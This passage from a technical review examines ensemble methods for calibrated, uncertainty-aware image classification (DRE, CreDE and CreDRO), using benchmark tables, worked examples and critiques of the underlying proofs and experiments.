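The third member has a larger λ than the second, and so a smaller ambiguity set, which contradicts the stated order. The order matters little, because the members train separately and their average is the same in any order. The size of the λ values matters more, because it makes the third member almost an ordinary ERM network and moves the second only modestly away from equal weights. On CIFAR-100, an example would need a loss of about 35, or a probability of roughly $10^{-15}$ for the correct class, to get twice the weight of an example with no loss.

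The results for individual members on CIFAR-100 partly fit this reading.

| Member (3% density) | λ | ECE, ResNet101 | ECE, ResNet152 | Accuracy, ResNet101 | Accuracy, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 14.35 | 13.31 | 68.22 | 69.65 |
| 2 | 50 | 1.39 | 3.39 | 69.03 | 70.00 |
| 3 | 500 | 11.96 | 14.78 | 72.86 | 70.24 |
| DRE | – | 1.20 | 2.09 | 74.68 | 74.37 |

The third member is about as badly calibrated as the first, as you would expect from two networks with nearly the same loss, so the members do not progress steadily from confident to cautious. The second member, by contrast, is very well calibrated on its own. With ResNet101, adding the other two lowered the ECE by only 0.19 points but raised accuracy by more than five points.

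The second member isn't especially under-confident either. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so with ResNet101 the member's average confidence must be within 1.4 percentage points of its 69.0% accuracy.

An 11% increase in weight on very bad mistakes seems too small to remove about 13 points of calibration error. The losses in the code may have been on a different scale from those in the formula, or the second run may have differed in some other way, such as its initial scores. The first explanation seems more likely, because the same setting also produced a well-calibrated member with ResNet152. Sapkota and colleagues also varied λ on CIFAR-100 and found that the second and third members needed very different values for a low ECE. So λ seems to affect calibration, but the published formula and settings don't explain the size of the effect.

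### What the theorem covers

Sapkota and colleagues also give a theoretical argument based on idealised images made up of patches. Each class has two main features, such as headlights and tyres for cars. Most training images show both, but a few "single-view" images show only one. The images also contain noise features, and some of these are main features of another class.

Their Lemma 1 states that, at every step of training, the network's parameters correlate more strongly with a rare single-view feature under a robust loss than under ERM. This is because the robust loss gives single-view images more weight, as they are hard. Theorem 2 concerns a new image of a car that shows only its headlights, along with a noise feature that an ERM network has memorised as a sign of a boat. It states that the robust network gives "boat" a lower probability than the ERM network does.

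The theorem concerns false confidence on images with misleading features. Sapkota and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee better accuracy, since "boat" may still score higher than "car". It compares two single networks, so it doesn't establish that the members of a robust ensemble disagree more. It also assumes that the new image belongs to a training class, so it doesn't cover a digit shown to a network trained only on animals and vehicles. Calibration also depends on the correct predictions, so a loss that lowered confidence in right and wrong answers alike could make it worse.

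The proof doesn't fully support Lemma 1. Sapkota and colleagues derive an upper limit on the correlation under each loss and show that the limit is higher under the robust loss, but this doesn't imply that the correlation itself is higher. The lemma also covers every training step, but once the robust network has learned the single-view images, their losses fall and their extra weight shrinks, so ERM may reach the same correlation later in training. Zhai and colleagues proved that the two methods converge to the same solution in very wide networks under certain conditions. The step to Theorem 2 assumes that learning the headlights better weakens the response to the misleading feature, which is plausible but not derived.

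Waterbirds tests the idea directly because some of its backgrounds are misleading. Sapkota and colleagues compared DRE with a sparse network ensemble (SNE), whose sub-networks also come from Edge-Popup but train independently with the ordinary loss. On misleading backgrounds, such as a landbird on water, DRE was 66.3% accurate and SNE 64.2%, and the ECE was 19.96% for DRE and 24.89% for SNE. On the usual backgrounds, the ECE was 8.67% for DRE and 9.50% for SNE, while DRE's accuracy was about a point lower. As the theorem would suggest, DRE helped more on misleading backgrounds, although its ECE there was still very large.

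The accuracies for the whole test set, 77.8% for DRE and 77.6% for SNE, don't fit these figures. The two kinds of background are almost equally common in the test set, so both accuracies should be close to 75%.

### Calibration and accuracy

SNE is generally the most useful comparison for DRE because it has the same architecture, number of members and total density. The table gives accuracy and ECE in per cent. The results on clean images are for 9% density. For the corrupted versions, the networks trained on clean images and then classified test images with fifteen kinds of damage, such as blur, noise, fog and heavy compression.

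| Test images | Network | Accuracy, SNE | Accuracy, DRE | ECE, SNE | ECE, DRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 94.70 | 94.60 | 2.51 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet101 | 94.48 | 94.28 | 3.51 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet101 | 75.69 | 74.68 | 9.02 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet152 | 75.22 | 74.37 | 10.89 | 2.09 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 78.93 | 78.57 | 15.73 | 10.92 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet101 | 78.61 | 78.00 | 15.56 | 10.19 |
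| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | ResNet101 | 54.74 | 54.11 | 24.22 | 14.28 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | ResNet152 | 54.00 | 53.21 | 20.54 | 8.13 |

DRE has a much lower ECE in every row, and its accuracy is 0.1 to 1.0 points lower. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, DRE also lowered the ECE with ResNet101, from 4.64% to 3.48% at 9% density and from 6.57% to 1.52% at 15%. These are single figures without error bars, but the differences are large and all in the same direction. DRE is still poorly calibrated on corrupted data, with errors of 8 to 14 points.

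A lower ECE doesn't show how the ensemble would behave in use. A hospital, for example, might accept predictions above 90% confidence and send the rest to a doctor. *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* warns that an aggregate calibration score can stay the same or improve even as the confidence of individual predictions crosses such a cutoff, changing which ones are accepted. Lower confidence could send many correct predictions to the doctor along with the wrong ones.

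Part of DRE's good calibration comes from its sparse members. A single Edge-Popup network at 9% density had an ECE of 14.62% on CIFAR-100 with ResNet101, compared with 16.89% for a dense one. Sparsity doesn't always improve calibration, since *Calibrating the Rigged Lottery* found that sparse training made overconfidence worse. The methods in that paper train the parameters, whereas Edge-Popup only selects connections.

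Sapkota and colleagues also applied the robust loss to ensembles of dense networks, and the gains there were much smaller.

| ECE (%) | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | CIFAR-100, ResNet101 | CIFAR-100, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ensemble, ordinary loss | 3.95 | 3.69 | 9.11 | 9.01 |
| Dense ensemble, robust loss | 3.90 | 2.97 | 8.23 | 7.57 |
| SNE, 15% density | 3.05 | 3.18 | 11.12 | 11.63 |
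| DRE, 15% density | 1.71 | 1.34 | 4.90 | 5.81 |

The robust loss made a large difference only in combination with Edge-Popup. With dense networks, it lowered the ECE by 0.05 to 1.44 points and accuracy by 0.6 to 1.0 points. Sapkota and colleagues suggest this is because dense networks with identical connections are harder to make different from one another. It may also be because dense networks fit the training data more completely, which leaves small losses and nearly equal weights.

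At a total density of 15%, going from three to five members lowered the ECE on CIFAR-10 from 1.71% to 0.84% with ResNet50 and from 1.34% to 0.62% with ResNet101. But the members also became sparser, each keeping 3% of the connections instead of 5%. In the earlier results, an ensemble of three members at 3% each had an ECE of 0.7% with both networks. At equal member density, the two extra members therefore made almost no difference to calibration, though they raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4 points. The improvement in ECE seems to come from making the members sparser.

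Sparsity also reduces the number of parameters and the amount of arithmetic needed for prediction. With ResNet50 at 15% density, DRE and SNE each use 3.5 million parameters, compared with 23.6 million for one dense network, and do about a third of the dense network's arithmetic. The savings are smaller during training because Edge-Popup keeps and updates a score for every connection in the dense network.

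### Disagreement and unfamiliar images

DRE's members disagree more than SNE's. Sapkota and colleagues measured how often the sub-networks predicted different labels for the same test image. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet50, the rate rose from 4.8% with SNE to 8.8% with DRE, and on CIFAR-100 it rose from 20% to 24%. For disagreement to help detect unfamiliar inputs, however, it has to rise more on them than on familiar test images like these, and Sapkota and colleagues don't report that comparison.

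Their test on unfamiliar classes used the ensemble's confidence instead of disagreement. They added house-number images from SVHN, equal to 20% of the test set, to the CIFAR test images and flagged every image on which the ensemble's confidence fell below a threshold. They measured performance with the F-score, which is high when most flagged images are from SVHN and most SVHN images are flagged. DRE had the highest F-score at the thresholds they tried.

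F-scores at fixed thresholds are less informative than an AUROC because they depend on the general level of confidence. Suppose one ensemble gives every familiar image a confidence of 0.99 and every unfamiliar one 0.90. A threshold of 0.8 flags none of the unfamiliar images. Another ensemble gives them 0.90 and 0.70, and the same threshold separates them perfectly. Both ensembles rank the images equally well, and a threshold of 0.95 would give the first a perfect score too. A higher F-score at every tested threshold shows better ranking only if those thresholds include the best one for each rival.

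### Would temperature scaling do as well?

The main tables compare DRE with methods whose confidence was not corrected after training. DRE's results may therefore arise only because adding a less confident member softens the ensemble's predictions. Temperature scaling also softens predictions, by dividing the logits by a single number T.

In the simplest case, the two are identical. Suppose the three members have the same logits z, except that one member's are halved. DRE averages logits, so the result is

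$$\frac{1}{3}\Big(z+z+\frac{z}{2}\Big)=\frac{z}{1.2}$$

which is temperature scaling with T = 1.2. Real members differ in more than scale, so DRE could do more than this, but only a comparison with a temperature-scaled SNE would show whether it does.

The appendix contains part of that comparison. Sapkota and colleagues trained a single Edge-Popup network on 80% of the training data and used the other 20% to choose the temperature.

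| ECE on clean images (%) | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | CIFAR-100, ResNet101 | CIFAR-100, ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sub-network, unscaled | 4.46 | 4.83 | 15.56 | 15.88 |
| One sub-network, scaled | 0.96 | 1.37 | 1.72 | 2.45 |
| SNE, unscaled | 2.51 | 3.51 | 9.02 | 10.89 |
| DRE | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.20 | 2.09 |

Scaling by a single number brought one sub-network's calibration error to within 0.7 points of DRE's in every case, far below that of the unscaled SNE. The scaled network was 0.9 to 1.6 points less accurate than DRE because it was one network instead of three and was trained on less data; scaling itself doesn't affect accuracy. Choosing a single number doesn't normally require a fifth of the training set, and DRE also has settings to choose, since its calibration depends on λ.

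SNE is more accurate than DRE on these datasets and starts with a lower ECE than a single sub-network, so a temperature-scaled SNE would probably match DRE on clean images. However, *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics* (2022) found that temperature scaling improved averaged ensembles only inconsistently, and that scaling the members before averaging made results much worse on one dataset.

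The corrupted images are a harder test, because a temperature chosen on clean images may be too low for them. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of scanner or hospital population. Ensembling improved calibration whichever correction they used, and correcting the members before averaging worked better under shift than correcting the average. Their results suggest that ensembles of temperature-scaled members could compete with DRE on shifted data, but Sapkota and colleagues tested temperature scaling only on clean images. Rescaling SNE's saved logits and repeating the corrupted-image tests would show how much of DRE's advantage remains. This would not require training another network if some clean images are available for choosing T.

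## Networks that predict probability intervals

DRE's members train on different losses, but each gives a single probability per class. In the Credal Deep Ensemble (CreDE), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, each member gives every class a lower and an upper probability. Ordinary cross-entropy trains the upper probability, and the robust top-δ loss trains the lower one. Wang and colleagues intend the gap to express uncertainty about how far future data will depart from the training data.

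### From scores to a credal set

A standard classifier's last layer outputs one raw score per class. A CreDE member's outputs two numbers per class, a midpoint $m$ and a half-length $h$, so the score for class $i$ is an interval from $m_i-h_i$ to $m_i+h_i$. The softplus function, $\ln(1+e^x)$, keeps the half-lengths positive. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the extra outputs increased a ResNet50 from 25.6 to 27.6 million parameters and the time per image from 5.5 to 5.7 milliseconds.

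Applying the ordinary softmax to the lower scores and then to the upper scores doesn't work. Take three classes with lower scores (−1, 0, 1) and upper scores (0, 1, 3). The "lower" probabilities would be (0.09, 0.24, 0.67) and the "upper" ones (0.04, 0.11, 0.84), which are the wrong way round for the first two classes. CreDE uses an interval softmax instead, which moves one class's score to the end of its interval and holds all the others at their midpoints:

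$$q_{L,i}=\frac{e^{m_i-h_i}}{e^{m_i-h_i}+\sum_{k\ne i}e^{m_k}}\qquad q_{U,i}=\frac{e^{m_i+h_i}}{e^{m_i+h_i}+\sum_{k\ne i}e^{m_k}}$$

For the same scores this gives:

| Class | m | h | Lower probability | Upper probability | Attainable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.039 | 0.100 | 0.039 to 0.100 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.254 | 0.111 to 0.254 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.547 | 0.899 | 0.647 to 0.850 |

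The credal set contains every distribution whose probabilities lie within all three intervals. It can't be empty, because the lower probabilities always add up to at most 1 (here 0.70) and the upper ones to at least 1 (here 1.25). Class C's interval is narrower in the last column because the probabilities of A and B add up to between 0.150 and 0.353, so the probability of C must be between 0.647 and 0.850.

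The most even distribution in this set has an entropy of 1.24 bits and the most concentrated one has 0.73 bits, so the entropy-difference score is 0.51 bits. CreDE predicts the class with either the highest attainable lower probability or the highest attainable upper probability, and both rules give C here.

### The two-part loss

Write $q_{U,n}$ and $q_{L,n}$ for the two bounds on the labelled class of example n. The loss is

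$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}-\ln q_{U,n}\;+\;\frac{1}{\delta N}\sum_{n\in S_\delta}-\ln q_{L,n}$$

where $S_\delta$ is the fraction δ of examples with the smallest lower bounds, which training selects separately in each batch. If the correct answer in the example above is C, the upper bound contributes a loss of 0.11. The lower bound has a loss of 0.60, which counts double at δ = 0.5 if the example is among the selected half and not at all otherwise.

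Wang and colleagues reason that the first part should produce optimistic probabilities because it treats the training data as representative of future data. The second part should produce pessimistic ones because it concentrates on hard examples, as if they will be more common in the future. On this view, a wide interval means that the prediction depends heavily on whether future data resemble the training data.

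The upper loss alone can't train the intervals, because it always falls as the half-lengths grow. Every class would end up with an interval from almost 0 to almost 1. The lower loss prevents this.

When δ is 1, both parts use every example with equal weight, and Wang and colleagues observed that the two bounds collapsed to a single value. Values of δ below 0.5 could destabilise training, as they can with the top-δ loss alone. The main experiments used δ = 0.5.

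### What the loss does to the width

The formula also explains the collapse. Hold the midpoints fixed and differentiate the loss on one example with respect to the half-length of its labelled class:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}=w\,(1-q_L)-(1-q_U)$$

Here w is the weight on the lower loss, either 1/δ or 0. Training narrows the interval when the expression is positive. At δ = 1, every w is 1 and the expression equals the interval's width, $q_U-q_L$, so training narrows the interval until its width is zero.

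With δ = 0.5, a selected example has w = 2. For class C above, the derivative is then 2 × 0.453 − 0.101 = 0.81, so training narrows the interval. If the example is not selected, the derivative is −0.10 and training widens it. The loss therefore directly narrows the intervals on hard training examples and widens them on easy ones, which is close to the reverse of the intended meaning. Lowering the lower bound for the correct class never reduces the cross-entropy, so this bound can fall on easy examples only because the top-δ rule gives them zero weight.

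This doesn't determine how wide the intervals will be on new images, since the midpoints also change during training and all images share the same network. A simpler reason to expect wide intervals on unfamiliar images is that the half-length is measured in raw scores, and a fixed half-length covers a larger range of probabilities when no class is clearly ahead. With two classes and h = 1, the interval runs from 0.27 to 0.73 if the midpoints are equal, but only from 0.953 to 0.993 if one midpoint is ahead by 4. The width therefore partly repeats the uncertainty already present in an ordinary classifier's probabilities.

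Another difficulty is that cross-entropy normally scores a complete probability distribution, but the lower bounds don't add up to 1. Wang and colleagues answer that, with a single correct label, cross-entropy uses only the probability of the labelled class. The loss on the lower bound therefore equals the loss on any distribution in the credal set that gives that class the same probability. In the worked example, however, no such distribution exists, because the loss uses 0.547 for class C and every distribution in the credal set gives that class at least 0.647.

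The defence also fails for labels that are themselves probabilities, such as 70% cat and 30% dog. Wang and colleagues (2026) accept that CreDE can't use such labels with this loss. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) explains that a scoring rule for credal sets has to account for all the distributions in the set, but CreDE's loss uses only two numbers per example.

Cross-entropy on the lower bound therefore doesn't justify reading the interval's width as an estimate of how different future data will be. The 2024 paper describes extending cross-entropy to lower and upper probabilities as an open research question, and gives no guarantee that future data will fall within the predicted bounds. The width may still be useful for ranking images, which experiments can test.

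### Averaging the members

A CreDE ensemble contains several of these networks, trained with the same δ but different random seeds. Its final interval for each class runs from the average of the members' attainable lower probabilities to the average of their attainable upper probabilities. The robust loss affects the width of each member's intervals, while differences between members still come from the seeds.

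Averaging also keeps disagreement between the members from widening the final interval. Suppose one member gives "cat" a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and another gives it between 0.2 and 0.4, with "dog" as the only alternative. The average runs from 0.4 to 0.6, which is no wider than either member's interval. Its entropy-difference score is only 0.03 bits, because every distribution in that range is nearly even. If both members had given 0.6 to 0.8, the score would be 0.25 bits. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty would thus be lower when its members disagreed.

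Wang and colleagues chose averaging because, they argue, uncertainty from random initialisation should disappear as the ensemble grows, leaving only uncertainty about the gap between training and test data. They also tried taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound, which would give 0.2 to 0.8 in the example. On CIFAR-10, with ensembles of two to ten members, this overestimated uncertainty and gave less steady detection results than averaging.

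### Accuracy and calibration in 2024

For their main tests, Wang and colleagues trained 15 CreDE members and 15 standard networks for each training dataset. They then formed 15 ensembles of each kind, each with five networks drawn at random, using the same seeds for both kinds. The ensembles share networks, so the paper's small error bars probably understate how much results would vary between separately trained ensembles.

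Besides ResNet50, they used VGG16 (an older image network) and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Calculating the ECE requires a single confidence for each prediction, so they calculated the ECE once from the attainable lower probability and once from the upper one. All figures below are percentages, and CreDE's accuracy is for predictions based on the lower probability.

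| Training data | Network | Accuracy, deep ensemble | Accuracy, CreDE | ECE, deep ensemble | ECE, CreDE lower | ECE, CreDE upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 93.32 | 93.75 | 1.31 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 85.53 | 87.94 | 8.15 | 2.03 | 6.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 90.43 | 93.60 | 1.81 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet50 | 75.80 | 79.54 | 3.92 | 3.66 | 2.68 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 77.92 | 78.41 | 24.15 | 59.30 | 16.85 |

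CreDE was more accurate in every row and usually better calibrated, but two of the comparisons were unequal because its members trained for longer. With ViT, CreDE's members trained for 40 epochs and the standard members for 25. On ImageNet, both kinds started from a pretrained network. CreDE's members then trained for five epochs and the standard members for three, and CreDE's learning rate was ten times as high.

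ECE is also an odd test for a bound, because a lower bound that allows for real uncertainty should lie below the accuracy, and ECE counts that gap as calibration error. Both bounds can have a low ECE only if they are close together. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet50, each bound's average must be within about 1.1 points of the accuracy, so the interval for the chosen class was on average no more than about two points wide. On ImageNet, the lower bound was very far from the accuracy, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the bound being conservative.

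### Detecting unfamiliar images

The paper's main results compare CreDE's entropy-difference score with a deep ensemble's mutual information. An appendix repeats the tests with total uncertainty, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction for a deep ensemble and the highest entropy in the credal set for CreDE. In the ImageNet tests, the unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-O, a collection of pictures that fall outside ImageNet's classes and are known to fool classifiers. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

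| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Network | Deep ensemble, mutual information | Deep ensemble, total | CreDE, entropy difference | CreDE, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | ResNet50 | 89.58 | 94.80 | 96.55 | 95.71 |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | ResNet50 | 86.87 | 88.80 | 88.10 | 89.02 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | ResNet50 | 73.83 | 78.53 | 78.55 | 79.44 |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | ResNet50 | 78.80 | 80.75 | 82.54 | 83.49 |
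| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | ResNet50 | 65.03 | 50.20 | 67.82 | 67.56 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | VGG16 | 82.19 | 84.50 | 87.68 | 87.05 |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | VGG16 | 78.58 | 79.40 | 82.56 | 82.14 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | ViT | 77.71 | 79.80 | 88.57 | 87.30 |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | ViT | 82.27 | 83.81 | 88.73 | 88.17 |

CreDE's entropy difference beat mutual information in every comparison, by between 1.2 and 10.9 points. Much of the lead with ResNet50 arose because mutual information is a weak score. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, switching the deep ensemble to total uncertainty reduced CreDE's lead from 7.0 points to 1.8. If each method uses its better score, CreDE's lead with ResNet50 ranges from 0.2 to 2.8 points. The lead is larger with VGG16 and ViT, although unequal training affects the ViT comparison.

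Wang and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate clean CIFAR-10 images from corrupted ones (CIFAR-10-C) and reported better detection with CreDE for all three architectures.

Another appendix tests the robust loss without intervals. Wang and colleagues trained standard ResNet50 networks on the top half of each batch and formed ordinary ensembles from them. These ensembles were less accurate than a standard deep ensemble, scoring 91.53% against 93.32% on CIFAR-10 and 68.34% against 75.80% on CIFAR-100. With mutual information as the score, their AUROC was 2.3 to 3.5 points lower in three of the four tests and 0.6 points higher in the other, CIFAR-100 against SVHN. In these experiments, the top-half loss alone did not produce CreDE's gains. CreDE may avoid the drop in accuracy because its upper bound is still trained on every example.

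### How much δ mattered

Wang and colleagues then varied δ for CreDE on CIFAR-10. The average scores in the last two rows are entropy differences.

| δ | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.9375 | 0.96875 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.75 | 94.55 | 94.47 | 94.56 | 93.87 | 93.99 |
| AUROC, SVHN (%) | 97.44 | 97.44 | 97.92 | 97.95 | 97.42 | 97.51 |
| AUROC, TinyImageNet (%) | 88.28 | 89.01 | 89.10 | 89.18 | 89.85 | 89.24 |
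| Average score, CIFAR-10 | 0.356 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Average score, SVHN | 1.609 | 0.245 | 0.255 | 0.259 | 0.161 | 0.157 |

(The first AUROC for SVHN should match the 96.55% in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

Detection hardly changed with δ. The AUROC at δ = 0.96875, which would leave out only four examples in a batch of 128, was about as good as at δ = 0.5, which leaves out half. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that CreDE is robust to the choice of δ. The result also suggests that heavy emphasis on hard examples contributed little to detection.

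The average score for CIFAR-10 fell to about a sixteenth of its original value as δ rose. A score of 0.25 would be typical of an SVHN image at δ = 0.625, but at δ = 0.5 it would be below the average for familiar images. The score can therefore be used to rank images within one ensemble, but a given score doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of uncertainty.

### Later results

The original code ran only in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) describes a new version in PyTorch, another such library. Wang and colleagues used this version for their 2026 comparison. They trained ResNet18 networks, which are smaller versions of ResNet50, from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The unfamiliar datasets included Places365 (photographs of scenes) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The table gives the AUROC for each method, computed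 using mutual information for the deep ensemble and the entropy difference for CreDE.

| Unfamiliar images | Deep ensemble, 5 members | CreDE, 5 members | Deep ensemble, 15 members | CreDE, 15 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.4 | 93.2 | 95.3 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| Places365 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 89.9 | 91.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.3 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 95.0 |
| ImageNet | 87.7 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 89.4 |

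With five members, CreDE led a deep ensemble by 0.8 points on SVHN, compared with 7.0 in the original ResNet50 experiment. On CIFAR-100 it led by 0.2 points, no more than the variation between runs. Its leads on Places365 and Fashion-MNIST were clearer. But on SVHN the deep ensemble was ahead with 15 members, and still led by 94.8 to 94.3 with 20.

Better training of the ordinary networks may explain part of the change. Five ordinary ResNet18 networks scored 92.4% on SVHN, compared with 89.58% in 2024 for five of the larger ResNet50 networks. The difference in accuracy also disappeared, with single members averaging 94.2% with CreDE and 94.3% with ordinary training. On histopathology images from unfamiliar scanners, CreDE's uncertainty scores appeared unreliable.

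The new code did fix CreDE's slow training. In the original implementation, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 74 seconds for a CreDE member and 16 seconds for a standard network. In the 2026 comparison, training five CreDE members took only 8% longer than training five standard ones.

Some of the same researchers have since produced intervals without a special loss. The credal wrapper, by Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, takes the lower and upper probabilities from the outputs of an ordinary deep ensemble after training. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025) compresses a deep ensemble into a single network that predicts intervals, which reduces the computation needed for each prediction.

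## Members that assume different amounts of shift

All members of a CreDE ensemble share the same δ, so they differ only in their random seeds. CreDRO, which Wang and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives each member a different δ. The members are ordinary networks that output one probability per class, and the ensemble's credal set comes from the spread of their predictions. Wang and colleagues interpret a wide spread as a sign that the prediction depends on how closely future data will resemble the training data.

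### How δ varies across the ensemble

CreDRO has one main setting, $\delta_G$, which is at least 0.5 and below 1. The first of the M members uses $\delta_G$ itself, and the rest follow in equal steps up to 1:

$$\delta_i=\delta_G+\frac{i-1}{M-1}\,(1-\delta_G)$$

Wang and colleagues call the member with the smallest δ the most conservative. The last member has δ = 1, which gives ordinary training. The table gives the values for five members with $\delta_G=0.5$ and batches of 128. Its last column is calculated from the cap of 1/δ on each example's weight.

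| Member | δ | Examples kept per batch | Weight on each | Largest share for a group that is 10% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 64 | 2 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.625 | 80 | 1.6 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 96 | 1.33 | 13.3% |
| 4 | 0.875 | 112 | 1.14 | 11.4% |
| 5 | 1 | 128 | 1 | 10% |

The last column shows how much shift each member allows for. In the hospital example, the new scanner supplied 10% of the scans, and network B became the better choice once its possible share exceeded one sixth (16.7%). If every scan from the same scanner has the same loss, member 1 ends up as network B and the other four as network A. The members then disagree on scans from the new scanner, as intended, although only one differs from the rest.

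This is a fairly narrow range of shifts. If the hospital replaced all its old machines, the new scanner's share would rise from 10% to 100%, but the most conservative member allows for at most 20%. A smaller δ would cover larger shifts, but Wang and colleagues set the lower limit at 0.5 because smaller values made training unstable.

In each training step, each member sorts the batch by its own losses and applies the batch-wise top-δ rule with its own cutoff, $\delta_i$. An image that is hard for one member may therefore be easy for another. If all five members ranked a batch in the same order, the hardest 64 examples would train every member, and the easiest 16 would train only the last one.

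The main experiments use cross-entropy, but the procedure works with any loss that trains a network to output probabilities. CreDRO can therefore learn from labels such as 70% cat and 30% dog, which CreDE can't use.

The members also start from different random seeds, so the predictions alone aren't enough to tell how much of the members' disagreement comes from δ and how much from the seeds.

### From predictions to a credal set

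For each class, CreDRO forms an interval from the lowest to the highest probability that any member gives. As with CreDE, these intervals define the credal set, which Wang and colleagues call a box credal set. Here is an invented example with two members and three classes.

| Class | Member 1 | Member 2 | Interval | Most even distribution | Most concentrated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
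| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.1 |

The most even distribution has an entropy of 1.58 bits and the most concentrated one has 0.92 bits, so the entropy-difference score is 0.66 bits. The most even distribution gives every class the same probability c, except that where c falls outside a class's interval, that class gets the nearest endpoint. The value of c is the one that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Here c is 0.35, which is too high for class C, so C gets its maximum of 0.30.

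The box also contains distributions that no weighted average of the members would produce, such as (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). If a weighted average of the two members gives class A 0.6, it gives class C only about 0.17. The convex hull, a smaller set, contains only the weighted averages. Wang and colleagues preferred the box because it takes less computation for large ensembles and gave slightly better detection.

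They had rejected this lowest-and-highest rule for CreDE, but it suits CreDRO better because the credal set should capture disagreement between members. But the score grows with the size of the ensemble, since adding a network can widen an interval but never narrow it. On familiar CIFAR-10 test images, the average score rose from 0.198 bits with five members to 0.265 with ten and 0.327 with twenty. A threshold chosen for five members would therefore flag too many images with twenty.

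### Two scores for the same disagreement

With two classes, the credal set is a single interval, so the entropy difference is easy to compare with mutual information. Suppose one member gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5.

The two predictions, 0.5 and 0.9, average 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits. The members' own entropies are 1 and 0.469 bits, which average 0.735, so the mutual information is 0.147 bits. Over the whole interval from 0.5 to 0.9, entropy is highest at 0.5, where it is 1 bit, and lowest at 0.9, where it is 0.469 bits, so the entropy difference is 0.531 bits. The width of the interval is 0.4.

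The entropy difference is always at least as large as mutual information. The averaged prediction lies inside the credal set, so its entropy can't exceed the set's maximum, and no member's entropy can be below the set's minimum. The larger value is therefore not evidence of better detection, which depends only on how a score ranks the images.

The rankings can differ a good deal, as four pairs of members show.

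| Member 1 | Member 2 | Mutual information (bits) | Entropy difference (bits) | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.147 | 0.531 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.047 | 0.412 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.2 |

The entropy difference is more than three times as high in the third row as in the second, even though the members in the third row both favour "cat" and those in the second disagree about which class is more likely. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier criticism of this measure, that moving a credal set towards an even split lowers the score even if every interval keeps its length.

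The entropy difference may not be a clean measure of disagreement, but in the experiments it detected unfamiliar images better for CreDRO than average interval width did. Scoring a ten-member CreDRO ensemble by interval width instead lowered its AUROC from 97.2% to 96.0% on SVHN and from 91.8% to 91.1% on CIFAR-100. For another credal method, which builds its credal sets from a single network, interval width gave the higher AUROC on all six unfamiliar datasets.

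The scores also differ when only one member disagrees with the rest. If nineteen members give 0.9 and one gives 0.5, the entropy difference is still 0.531 bits, while mutual information drops to 0.034. Using the entropy difference should help CreDRO, because only a few of its members allow for a large shift and an average would dilute their predictions. But one badly trained network can then raise the ensemble's score on many images.

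### Detecting unfamiliar images

The main benchmark is the 2026 comparison of ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, which also included CreDE. CreDRO used $\delta_G=0.5$. The deep ensemble's score is again mutual information, while CreDE and CreDRO use the entropy difference. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Unfamiliar images | Deep ensemble, 5 members | CreDRO, 5 members | Deep ensemble, 20 members | CreDE, 20 members | CreDRO, 20 members |
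|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.4 | 96.6 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 97.4 |
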